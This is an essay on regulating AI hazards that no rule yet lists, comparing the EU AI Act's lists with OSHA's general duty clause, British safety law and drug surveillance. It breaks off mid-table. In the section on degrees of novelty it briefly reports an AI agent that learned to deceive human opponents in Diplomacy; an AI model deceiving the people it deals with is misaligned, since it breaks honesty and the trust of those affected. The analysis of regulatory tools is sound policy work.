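# Regulating AI when the hazards cannot yet be enumerated

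## Hazard lists and the tools that work without them

Most AI regulation works from hazard lists, which are legal texts that name certain dangers, uses or kinds of incident and attach duties to them. Some hazards, meaning sources of possible harm, fall outside the wording of every rule in force. Lawyers and engineers have several tools for these unlisted hazards, most of them older than AI and used in industries such as medicine and aviation. How well these tools work matters more for AI than for most products, because even the developers of a modern AI model cannot predict everything it will be able to do.

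### How the EU AI Act works

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the best-known law of this type. It sorts AI systems by the perceived danger of each use because, according to *Recital 26* (reproduced by DATUREX), the rules should match "the intensity and scope of the risks". The Act does most of this sorting with two lists.

Article 5 originally listed eight banned practices, including certain kinds of manipulation, exploitation and surveillance, and those bans have applied since February 2025. The other list covers "high-risk" uses, which remain legal but carry heavy duties. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The education entry covers software that grades students or monitors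 them for cheating during tests. The essential services entry covers credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud.

Almost every entry in Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose, meaning the purpose for which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) offers it. If that purpose is on the list, the provider must manage risks continuously and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Otherwise, most of the Act's duties do not apply, unless the system is part of a product that older safety law already covers, such as a machine. The Annex III duties do not start until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

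*Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add a use to the list without a new law only if the use lies in one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas requires new legislation. *Article 112*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to review both lists every year, but to report on new area headings only by August 2028 and every four years after that. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU calls the Act "flexible and future-proof", which is fair for uses inside the eight areas but overstated for uses outside them.

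Legislators have decent reasons for regulating by list. A company can read the list and learn whether it has duties, and nobody is fined for conduct the law never mentioned. Enforcement is also easier, because an inspector who finds a listed product does not have to prove that products of its type are dangerous. When EU governments debated amendments to the Act in early 2026, Finland objected that adding new prohibited practices would "reduce predictability" (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

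Lists don't provide complete certainty, though. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that even the listed bans require a case-by-case assessment. Lists also cover too much. The same 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old wording could have covered systems that the drafters never meant to treat as high-risk.

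### Why lists fit general-purpose AI badly

A list of uses suits a product with a specific purpose, but a general-purpose model can draft contracts, write software and give medical advice for different people. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) shows how awkwardly the test of intended use applies to AI agents, meaning AI models that take actions with software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. A provider can hardly state the purpose of a system that it sells for nearly any purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 therefore treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes the high-risk uses in all its materials. A bare disclaimer does not count if those uses remain feasible and foreseeable. This closes an obvious loophole but does not address harms outside the eight areas.

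Another difficulty is that models can develop abilities their developers did not plan, and legislators cannot list the dangers of an ability that even the developer has not yet discovered. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt describes a model that failed completely at a set of logic and mathematics questions until its developers simply trained it for longer, after which it answered almost all of them correctly. Kolt adds that people observe only the abilities they test for, so a model already on the market may have others, which some researchers call a capabilities overhang.

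Hazards also depend on the setting. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, points out that systems that diagnose disease, steer cars or predict students' grades can do quite different kinds of damage, to people with quite different legal protections. The setting can matter even when the system and the task stay the same. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After Anthropic improved the model and the oversight, the results in its own offices got much better, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

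Paz (2025) takes the criticism further in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that classification itself shifts the harm because companies design their products to fall into the more lightly regulated category. The working paper offers no data for this, but the incentive is real, and the Commission's draft guidelines on disclaimers make most sense as a response to it.

Only part of the Act is a list. It also has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers who adopt the voluntary Code of Practice under those rules are expected to look for risks beyond the named ones.

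### Three degrees of novelty

"Unlisted" covers three rather different situations, and a tool that handles one of them may be useless for another.

The mildest is a wording gap, where the list includes the kind of danger but its wording doesn't cover a particular form of it. Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". A general chatbot's answers might happen to tilt undecided voters towards one party, though nobody built it or used it for campaigning. Annex III would not cover it because nobody intended that influence. The ban on manipulation may not apply either. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban requires both significant harm and techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A court might stretch those words to cover a bias that nobody chose, but a company could not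 be sure of that in advance.

A known gap exists when researchers or the public know of a danger that no rule names. AI systems that produce fake nude pictures of real people are a recent example. People knew of these "nudification" apps well before July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them to the AI Act's bans, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Some of the conduct could already break criminal law, but Article 5 of the Act did not list the systems themselves until the amendment.

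The remaining degree is surprise, where nobody on record expected the hazard. Clean examples are hard to find. Kolt cites an AI agent that unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents in the strategy game Diplomacy, but players of that game often break promises, so a careful person might have predicted it. The model that suddenly mastered logic questions is a better example, but it harmed no one. Surprises are also hard to confirm, because one forgotten paper could show that someone had predicted the hazard.

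### Five tools

A general duty is a legal obligation to keep people reasonably safe, stated without naming the dangers. The legislator only has to decide in advance who owes the duty and to whom. Courts usually also require the harm to be foreseeable, meaning that a careful person could have expected that kind of harm. A general duty therefore easily covers wording gaps and known gaps, but it is weak against surprises because the defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

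Licensing bans the sale or use of a product until an authority has approved it, so a product that nobody understands stays off the market. The authority can do this without knowing what will go wrong, but it must know which products to hold back and what evidence to ask for, and examiners tend to take their questions from past failures.

Post-market surveillance is the systematic monitoring of a product in use, by its maker or an authority, for harms that nobody found before release. Monitoring can start without any theory of the danger, but those doing it must know roughly how many people use the product and how often the bad outcome occurs without it. Otherwise, they could mistake a hundred extra cases for chance.

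Incident reporting is a duty or an invitation to tell an authority about specific harmful or alarming events, which can include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend it for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The person who reports need not understand the cause. But the drafter of the rule must set a reporting threshold, the conditions an event has to meet before the law requires a report, and drafters often do this by listing hazards, as California's own law on reportable incidents does. A catch-all clause can make such a list less restrictive by extending it to anything else of similar gravity. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well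 as adjust the number.

In open-ended testing, people try to make a system fail in any way they can, so they do not have to name the possible failures beforehand. They do need access to the system, enough time, and some idea of what would count as a failure. Of the five tools, open-ended testing and licensing can work before anybody is hurt.

### Four questions for every tool

To compare such different tools one has to put the same questions to each.

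- *Reach*: did the rule cover the hazard before anyone listed it?
- *Detection*: who noticed the hazard, and how long after the first harm?
- *Response*: what changed as a result, whether in the product, the company's conduct or the law?
- *Cost*: what burden or false alarms came with the tool?

A regulatory tool can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A broad duty can have excellent reach but detect nothing because nobody is looking for hazards. A reporting system can detect a hazard within days, but this changes nothing if the authority that reads the reports has no power to act. The burden a tool imposes also matters, because a ban on all AI would score perfectly on reach.

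The nudification ban shows how a hazard list can miss a hazard until it is widespread. The Act did not cover nudification apps until it was amended, and events outside the law exposed the gap. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* places the ban "in the wake of the scandal involving Grok", the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the amending regulation refers to "widespread use" of such systems. The apps spread even though the Act's yearly review of Article 5, a procedure for spotting such gaps, had been running since 2024.

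The response, once it came, was quick by the standards of EU legislation. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to AKOS, the bans take effect on 2 December 2026. One drawback is that the drafters used many hundreds of words to set out what the ban does not cover, from virtual clothes fitting to mammograms and cartoonish drawings.

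The new entry covers systems built to make such images. It also covers other systems if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This second part is a small general duty, limited to one hazard. EU legislators apparently thought a list of intended purposes would be inadequate even for a hazard they could describe in detail.

### Can anyone prepare for a harm that nobody can foresee?

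Economists use "risk" more narrowly than ordinary legal usage does, for situations where people can say what might happen and roughly how likely each outcome is. They speak of "uncertainty" when people cannot do this, sometimes because they do not know what the outcomes are. A risk manager lists the possible harms, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the products. A harm missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however probable and severe it is, and better estimates for the listed harms do not correct that error.

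Bronwyn Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) uses this distinction to argue against current AI regulation. Generative models are complex and changeable, and companies release them into human institutions that are also complex and that nobody fully understands. Howell argues that regulation by risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody could know beforehand, but can still discourage useful innovation. Some harm is inevitable while society learns, so Howell prefers rules for specific uses, redress after harm happens, and insurance.

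Kolt accepts that unknown unknowns are by definition impossible to forecast reliably, but argues that regulators can prepare without a forecast. Public health officials prepare for epidemics without knowing what the next virus will be, and financial regulators prepare for crashes without knowing when the next one will come. Kolt wants similar preparation for "algorithmic black swans", rare AI failures with extreme consequences that look obvious afterwards, and proposes five principles. Regulators should make anticipating large-scale harm an explicit goal. They should use varied strategies that are unlikely to fail together, choose strategies that can scale up quickly, and keep experimenting with new ones. When they weigh costs against benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst cases.

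Kolt and Howell disagree most sharply about what happens after harm occurs. Redress and insurance work when victims can be fully compensated and someone has the money to do it. Neither condition is likely to hold for some of Kolt's examples, which include failures of critical infrastructure and damage to political institutions. Kolt adds that AI companies have little reason to prevent such diffuse harms because they do not bear the cost. Insurance is also a problem on Howell's own premises, because an insurer has to set a premium and an outcome that nobody can describe is very hard to price. Howell's rules for specific uses are also a form of hazard list.

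Most of the catastrophes in *Algorithmic Black Swans* are dangers that researchers have already described, such as the use of drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons. This weakens Kolt's position, because it is easier to show that regulators neglect known dangers than that they can prepare for unknown ones. The "extra weight" for the worst case is also unquantified, and if regulators cannot estimate how probable a catastrophe is, it is hard to say how much caution would be too much.

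The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that a lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. The strong form requires anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show first that it is safe. The standard objection to the strong form is that caution has hazards too. A regulator who keeps a medical AI system off the market protects patients from its unknown errors, but illnesses it would have caught may go undetected. Applied strictly, the strong form forbids both allowing the system and blocking it. The weak form avoids this objection but gives little guidance on how much protection to require.

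Kaminski replies, in effect, that the usual alternative, risk regulation, is not neutral either. It starts from a decision to use the technology and try to fix it, so the question of whether to use it at all rarely comes up. Kaminski would include some precaution and some liability within a system of risk regulation. Howell's central claim about surprises, that no rule can target a harm nobody has imagined, seems right. But an authority may still be able to limit the damage by approving a release in stages or watching a product closely in its first months, since it can do either without knowing what harm to look for.

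### Why the record is biased

The evidence on whether such measures work is incomplete, because people can study only the hazards that someone has found. Suppose testers find 40 failure modes in a model. Their method's success rate is 40 divided by the total number of failure modes in the model, which is unknown. They have found 80% if the total is 50, but only 1% if it is 4,000.

The same gap tends to make detection look faster than it is for new technologies. The average delay between first harm and discovery can include only hazards that people have discovered, so it leaves out the slowest cases. A hazard that takes ten years to notice cannot appear in the records of a technology that has been in wide use for four years.

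Hindsight is another source of error. After a failure, people look for earlier warnings and usually find one, so they come to see a surprise as a known gap. This makes general duties look more effective than they are, because a court can say the defendant should have prevented a harm that seems foreseeable afterwards.

Prevention leaves little evidence that it worked. An industry with a good reporting system can look more dangerous than one without, because more of its incidents are recorded. When an authority refuses to license a model, it has no victims to point to, whether the model was dangerous or harmless.

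## The general duty clause in workplace safety law

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 imposes a general duty on employers without listing specific dangers. Section 5(a)(1), known as the general duty clause, requires every employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious injury. The Act also lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, write detailed standards for particular dangers, such as fixed ladders. The clause covers hazards that those standards leave out. In *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), a case about killer-whale shows, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit quoted a congressional committee's explanation that the clause would protect employees in "such unique circumstances that no standard has yet been enacted".

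### What the government has to prove

OSHA enforces the Act by issuing citations, which usually carry a fine and an order to fix the problem. An employer can contest a citation before an administrative judge, then before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of OSHA, and finally in a federal appeals court. In a case under the clause, the government must prove four things, which OSHRC discussed in detail in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.*, a 2019 decision about a roofer's death.

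- *A hazard existed.* Something in the workplace exposed employees to a "significant risk" of harm. A bare possibility is not enough.
- *The hazard was recognised.* Either the employer or its industry knew that the condition was dangerous.
- *It was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.* The government does not have to show that an accident was likely, only that an accident, if it happened, would probably kill or badly injure someone.
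- *A feasible remedy existed.* The government must name a measure that the employer could afford and carry out, and that would remove the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHRC also asks whether the employer knew of the conditions on site, or could have discovered them with reasonable diligence. Under an ordinary standard, the government does not have to prove most of this, because OSHA had to justify the danger and the remedy when it wrote the rule.

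### SeaWorld and the killer whales

On 24 February 2010, during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, Florida, the killer whale Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau off a shallow platform and drowned her. OSHA had no standard on killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the clause. On appeal SeaWorld did not dispute that whales could kill trainers. It argued that it had not "recognised" a hazard, because it believed its training programme controlled the danger. It also argued that OSHA's remedy of barriers or a minimum distance would change the nature of the trainers' job.

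The judges used SeaWorld's own records to answer its first argument. Tilikum had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991, and SeaWorld's rules kept guests well back from the pool walls when he was near, which makes little sense unless he could hurt people on land. The company's incident reports described whales that bit trainers or pulled them into the water, sometimes without any of the warning signs that trainers had learned to watch for. In 2006, one whale repeatedly dragged a trainer underwater by the foot for about ten minutes. SeaWorld had itself separated Tilikum from the trainers after Brancheau's death, so it could hardly claim that this remedy was impossible. The court upheld the citation by two votes to one.

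An awkward side effect of proving recognition this way is that a company that investigates and records its near misses creates the evidence that it knew of the hazard. Inspectors have less evidence against a company that keeps no records, although they can still point to what the rest of the industry knew.

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, dissented. In an earlier case about the chemical manufacturer Pelron, OSHRC had refused to treat the normal activities of a dangerous industry as "recognised hazards", since an employer could never free the workplace of them. Kavanaugh thought close contact with whales was as much a part of SeaWorld's show as tackling is of American football, which OSHA says it will not regulate. The majority replied that *Pelron* only excuses employers from preventing hazards that cannot be prevented, and that whale shows could go on with the trainers at a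 distance. It declined to discuss football because SeaWorld had not raised the comparison before OSHRC. Kavanaugh's question was reasonable and the majority's answer to it was weak, but the wording of a general duty does not provide a better one.

### Heat on a roof in Ohio

In the *Sturgill* case, the clause failed against a much more familiar danger, heat. On 1 August 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker started his first day with a roofing crew in Miamisburg, Ohio. It was 72°F (22°C) when he began at 6:30 a.m. and about 82°F (28°C) when he collapsed shortly before noon. His body temperature at the hospital was 105.4°F (40.8°C), and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke. An administrative judge upheld OSHA's citation, but OSHRC overturned it in 2019 by two votes to one because it found that the government had proved neither a hazard nor a feasible remedy.

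The dispute about the hazard was mainly over a National Weather Service chart, which combines temperature and humidity into a "heat index" and gives four warnings, from "caution" to "extreme danger". The warnings apply to prolonged exposure or strenuous activity. The majority concluded that the crew had spent at most two hours in the lowest warning band, and the government had never established how long "prolonged" is. The administrative judge had added 15°F to the heat index for direct sun, but the chart gives that as the maximum. The government's medical expert had added 7.5°F without properly explaining the figure. Cynthia Attwood, the dissenting commissioner, relied instead on the foreman's estimate that the roof was ten degrees hotter than the ground, which would have put the crew in the second band.

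The majority also refused to infer the hazard from the man's death. A temperature that kills one person may leave others unharmed, and this man had congestive heart failure, which the company did not know about and discrimination law barred it from asking about. In the SeaWorld case, by contrast, the administrative judge had taken the trainer's death as proof that the hazard existed.

The government had proposed five measures to reduce the hazard, including rest breaks adjusted to the weather, a drinking routine and a schedule for getting new workers used to the heat. The majority read these as alternatives, so the government lost if the company had adequately carried out any one of them. It found that the company had done so by giving the man the lightest job and offering him water, shade and extra breaks. Attwood objected that the measures formed a single programme, since drinking water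 does not remove the need to rest. She added that the man had worked in a black sweater and that the foreman had noticed and said nothing. Attwood has the better argument about how to protect workers from heat, but the government's own statements supported the majority's reading. Its brief described at least four separate ways to reduce the hazard, and at oral argument its lawyer at first agreed that it had to show that all five were inadequate.

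OSHRC's chairman, Heather MacDougall, wrote separately that "excessive heat" is too vague to be a hazard, because employers can't tell at what temperature their duty begins. Courts have usually answered this objection by applying the clause only where a reasonably careful employer in the same industry would have known to take the precaution. This limit is fair to employers, but it ties the duty even more closely to existing practice.

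### A duty that follows knowledge

Recognition is the main obstacle to applying the clause to a new hazard, though it did not decide *Sturgill*. The majority there relied on other grounds, and Attwood found recognition easy to prove from the foreman's remarks about the hot day. *The General Duty Clause*, an article in the trade magazine *Safety+Health*, lists three dangers that OSHA policed through the clause because it had no standard for them: combustible dust, "gas blows" (cleaning pipes by forcing flammable gas through them) and diacetyl, a chemical in butter flavouring. All three were known gaps by then, and the clause worked as Congress intended.

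Diacetyl was not always a known hazard. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2002 that a doctor had alerted Missouri's health department in 2000 to eight former workers from one microwave popcorn factory with a severe lung disease. Investigators then traced the disease to the flavouring. While those eight people were falling ill, OSHA would have struggled to show that popcorn makers recognised the hazard. The disease was not a complete surprise, however, because federal investigators had seen two similar cases at an Indiana flavouring plant in 1985 without finding the cause.

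The fourth element creates a second delay, since somebody must also know how to prevent the harm. OSHA cited the US Postal Service five times between September 2016 and January 2017 over heat incidents involving seven letter carriers. National Law Review's *OSHA Fails to Prove Feasible, Effective Abatement for Excessive Heat Hazard* (2023) reports that OSHRC accepted the heat hazard, settling a question left open since *Sturgill*, but threw out four of the five citations because OSHA had not proved a feasible remedy. The reasonable-care duties that lawmakers have proposed for AI developers depend just as much on what a defendant could have known and could have done about it.

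### How often OSHA uses the clause

OSHA issues fewer than 1,000 citations a year under the clause and more than 61,000 for breaches of its standards, according to *A Guide to OSHA’s General Duty Clause* from LHSFNA, a health and safety fund for construction labourers. The clause accounts for at most about 1.6% of the total. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* attributes this low share partly to the four-part test. But OSHA uses the clause only where no standard applies, so a low share is to be expected and does not show that the clause has failed.

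Employers often contest these citations. OSHRC publishes its decisions one by one, and there seems to be no reliable overall success rate. In the heat cases described here, the government lost at least five of six citations. That figure probably makes the clause look less effective than it is, because an employer who accepts a citation and fixes the problem never appears before OSHRC.

### The attempt to narrow it

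OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposes to give up some of the agency's power under the clause. OSHA now provisionally agrees with Kavanaugh's dissent and cites the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance.

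Under the proposal, an employer would not have to remove a hazard if the risky activity is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, if eliminating the hazard would fundamentally alter the activity, and if the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard. OSHA names six sectors where this might apply, including animal performance, motorsports and some kinds of journalism, but says there may be others, so the list of exceptions would be open-ended, like the duty itself.

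OSHA estimates that the change would affect only about 1,500 employees and save employers roughly $514,000 a year. These figures seem at odds with an argument based on vast economic significance, although OSHA's concern is how far the power might reach if an agency used it broadly. The estimate of affected employees is also doubtful, since Sports Litigation Alert's *OSHA Seeks To Disclaim Authority Over Sports And Entertainment Workers* counts more than 4,000 players in the four biggest American sports leagues alone.

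Opponents worry more about where the exception would end. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* suggests the exception could cover emergency response, since nobody can take all the danger out of firefighting. In the same article, Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer for companies and trade associations, defends the proposal as a way to tell inspectors when an inspection is worth making. Safety+Health's *NSC joins 14 states in urging OSHA to withdraw proposed changes* reports that fourteen states and the National Safety Council, a non-profit safety organisation, want OSHA to withdraw the proposal. OSHA opened hearings on this and other deregulatory proposals on 19 August 2026. *Nothing Is Final Yet*, from NASP, an association of safety professionals, stresses that employers must follow the existing rules until OSHA issues final ones.

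### The British duty

Britain adopted a broader duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, two years after a committee under Lord Robens concluded that the country had too much detailed safety law. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends a similar duty to members of the public whom the business may affect. Neither section expressly limits the duty to "recognised" hazards.

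The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only where these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, once prosecutors have shown that people faced a risk, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Court of Appeal accepted this reversal of the burden of proof in *R v Davies* (2002), partly because the employer is the one who knows what precautions were available.

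The British burden of proof could well have changed the result in *Sturgill*, which OSHA lost partly because it had not specified what more the company should have done. The company scheduled three breaks a day and left any others to the workers. A British prosecutor would still have had to prove that the roof was dangerously hot, but the company would then have had to explain why it could not reasonably have insisted on more breaks for a new man in the heat, or told him to take off a black sweater.

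British prosecutors can also bring a case before anyone is injured. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's air-conditioning cooling towers in London. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that the bacteria had escaped into the air where passers-by could inhale them. The Court of Appeal held that "risk" means the possibility of danger and upheld the conviction.

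The court in this case extended the duty to a harm that had not happened, but the case does not show that the duty covers harms nobody had imagined. Scientists had identified the bacteria after an outbreak in Philadelphia in 1976, and by the time of the prosecution building managers knew that cooling towers could spread them. In *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added that the Act covers material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones. An employer faced with a hazard nobody had foreseen could argue that nobody would have thought the risk material, or that a precaution nobody had thought of was not reasonably practicable.

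### Did workplaces become safer?

Fatal accidents at work have become much rarer in Britain since the Act. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, counted 651 employees killed in 1974 and 124 workers, including the self-employed, in the year to March 2025. This fall of about four fifths, which supporters of general duties often cite, cannot simply be credited to the Act. Deaths were already falling before 1974. Coal mining has almost disappeared, as has much heavy industry, so far fewer people now do the most dangerous jobs. Parliament and ministers also kept adding detailed regulations under the Act. Deaths fell greatly in the United States too, under its narrower clause, from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023 by OSHA's count, although the two countries count differently.

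The best experimental evidence concerns inspections. California's state safety agency randomly selects some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection, so researchers can compare them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 others. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival.

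This is strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but it does not test the general duty. All 818 workplaces had the same legal duties, and only the inspections differed. Inspectors also spend most of their time on specific standards, so the reduction in injuries may have come largely from hazards those standards already list. A proper experiment on the clause would need a group of employers exempt from it, but Congress applied it to the whole country at once.

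### Reach, detection, response and cost

The clause works well against dangers that somebody already understands. SeaWorld had a duty to protect its trainers from killer whales even if nobody at OSHA had thought of that danger before 2010. The British duty covers somewhat more because prosecutors need not prove that the hazard was recognized, but both laws offer little protection against a danger that nobody anticipated.

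The clause is weakest at detecting hazards. OSHA cited SeaWorld 19 years after the orca Tilikum first killed a trainer. After investigating an attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park, California's inspectors warned in 2007 that only ending work in the water could guarantee the trainers' safety, but they issued no citation. OSHA now looks for heat hazards through a programme, renewed in April 2026, that gives priority to inspections in 55 high-risk industries, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

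The response to a hazard depends on the employer as well as the regulator. SeaWorld stopped its trainers from performing in deep water with any of its whales soon after Brancheau's death, four years before the appeals court ruled. Federal action on heat has been much slower. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives October 2027 as the planned date for a final federal heat standard, 15 years after the roofer died in Ohio, though seven states have already written their own rules. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the two commissioners in the *Sturgill* majority complained that OSHA was using the clause as a substitute for writing standards. The delay over heat gives that complaint some support, although without the clause OSHA would have had no way to police heat in the meantime.

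Most of the direct cost is in litigation. OSHA proposed a $70,000 penalty for SeaWorld's violation of the clause, and after a nine-day hearing the administrative judge reduced it to $7,000 because the violation had not been wilful. Sturgill Roofing was under a citation for more than six years before OSHRC threw it out. Not knowing exactly what the law requires also burdens employers, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

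## Medicines and AI medical devices: approval followed by surveillance

To enforce the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove that a hazard existed and that somebody recognised it. Medicines law puts the burden of proof on the company instead. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, generally through at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (2019). The FDA can refuse approval simply because the tests are inadequate, without naming or even suspecting a particular harm.

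The trials can also reveal unlisted hazards, because doctors record whatever goes wrong with the patients, predicted or not. Proposals to license the most capable AI models would impose the same burden of proof.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused missing or shortened limbs and other defects in roughly 10,000 babies before Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961.

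An American company, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Under the law of the time, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, objected repeatedly, first because the safety data were poor and then because British doctors had reported nerve damage in patients. Kelsey did not know that the drug also caused birth defects, a far worse danger that no doctor had yet traced to it, but her objections kept it off the American market.

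The protection was incomplete because Richardson-Merrell had sent samples to more than 1,000 American doctors under the loose rules for experimental drugs, and some American babies were born with the defects. It also depended partly on luck, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove also that their drugs work, and to wait for the FDA's actual approval.

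Some governments also began to monitor medicines after they went on sale. According to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* (2025), the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first to set up spontaneous reporting systems, in which doctors voluntarily report suspected side effects to an authority.

### What a clean trial can rule out

Surveillance is necessary because even an honest trial misses rare reactions. Suppose *n* patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction. The true rate of that reaction, *p*, could still be above zero. If each patient runs that risk independently, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p*, the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well, is the rate that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3 when *p* is small, so the bound is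 about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If there are no cases in a trial of 3,000 patients, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If a hundred million people then use the product, as many as 100,000 could have the reaction without contradicting the trial. To bring that number down to 100, the company would need a trial of three million patients with no cases. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge.

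By the same rule, a trial needs about 3/*p* patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine turned out to cause a rare, dangerous clotting disorder. *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) cites a British estimate of 15.1 cases per million first doses. A trial would have needed about 200,000 vaccinated people to be fairly sure of including one case, and doctors would probably have attributed a single case to chance.

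Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule assumes that the trial's patients resemble later users, that the reaction appears before the trial ends and that somebody notices it. If a drug slightly raises the rate of heart attacks in elderly people, the extra cases are hard to notice among the many that would have happened anyway.

### Safety problems found after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often such problems emerge. The study followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed warnings" (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA safety communications up to February 2017.

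Janet Fricker, reporting the results for the cancer news site ecancer, lists 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% of the medicines had at least one event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Only three of these medicines left the market, so the count does not imply that the FDA should have refused almost a third of them. We also cannot tell from the count how many of the hazards were unexpected. Some boxed warnings concern side effects that researchers had already seen signs of in the trials, though only later use showed how serious they were.

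*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on weaker evidence. It found later safety actions for 36 of them, or 69.2%, after a median of 2.2 years. This share is not comparable with the one in the older study, which was less than half as large, because Downing and colleagues left out new "warnings and precautions", a milder label change that nearly all of the 36 drugs had received. Only six received a boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

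### Finding a signal in incomplete reports

Regulators learn of many new side effects from spontaneous reports, but most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those doctors had reported to the official system. The median share that went unreported was 94%. It was only slightly lower, at 85%, in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

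Even severe, conspicuous drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (2022) describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off in sheets. Only 4% of 674 cases reached the national reporting programme. Underreporting persists, but *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (2026) argues that spontaneous reports remain central because they can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials miss.

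With so many reports missing, an authority can't calculate how often a drug causes a reaction, but it can check whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple measure of this in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using data from Britain's Yellow Card reporting scheme. The numbers below are invented.

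| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 480 | 500 |
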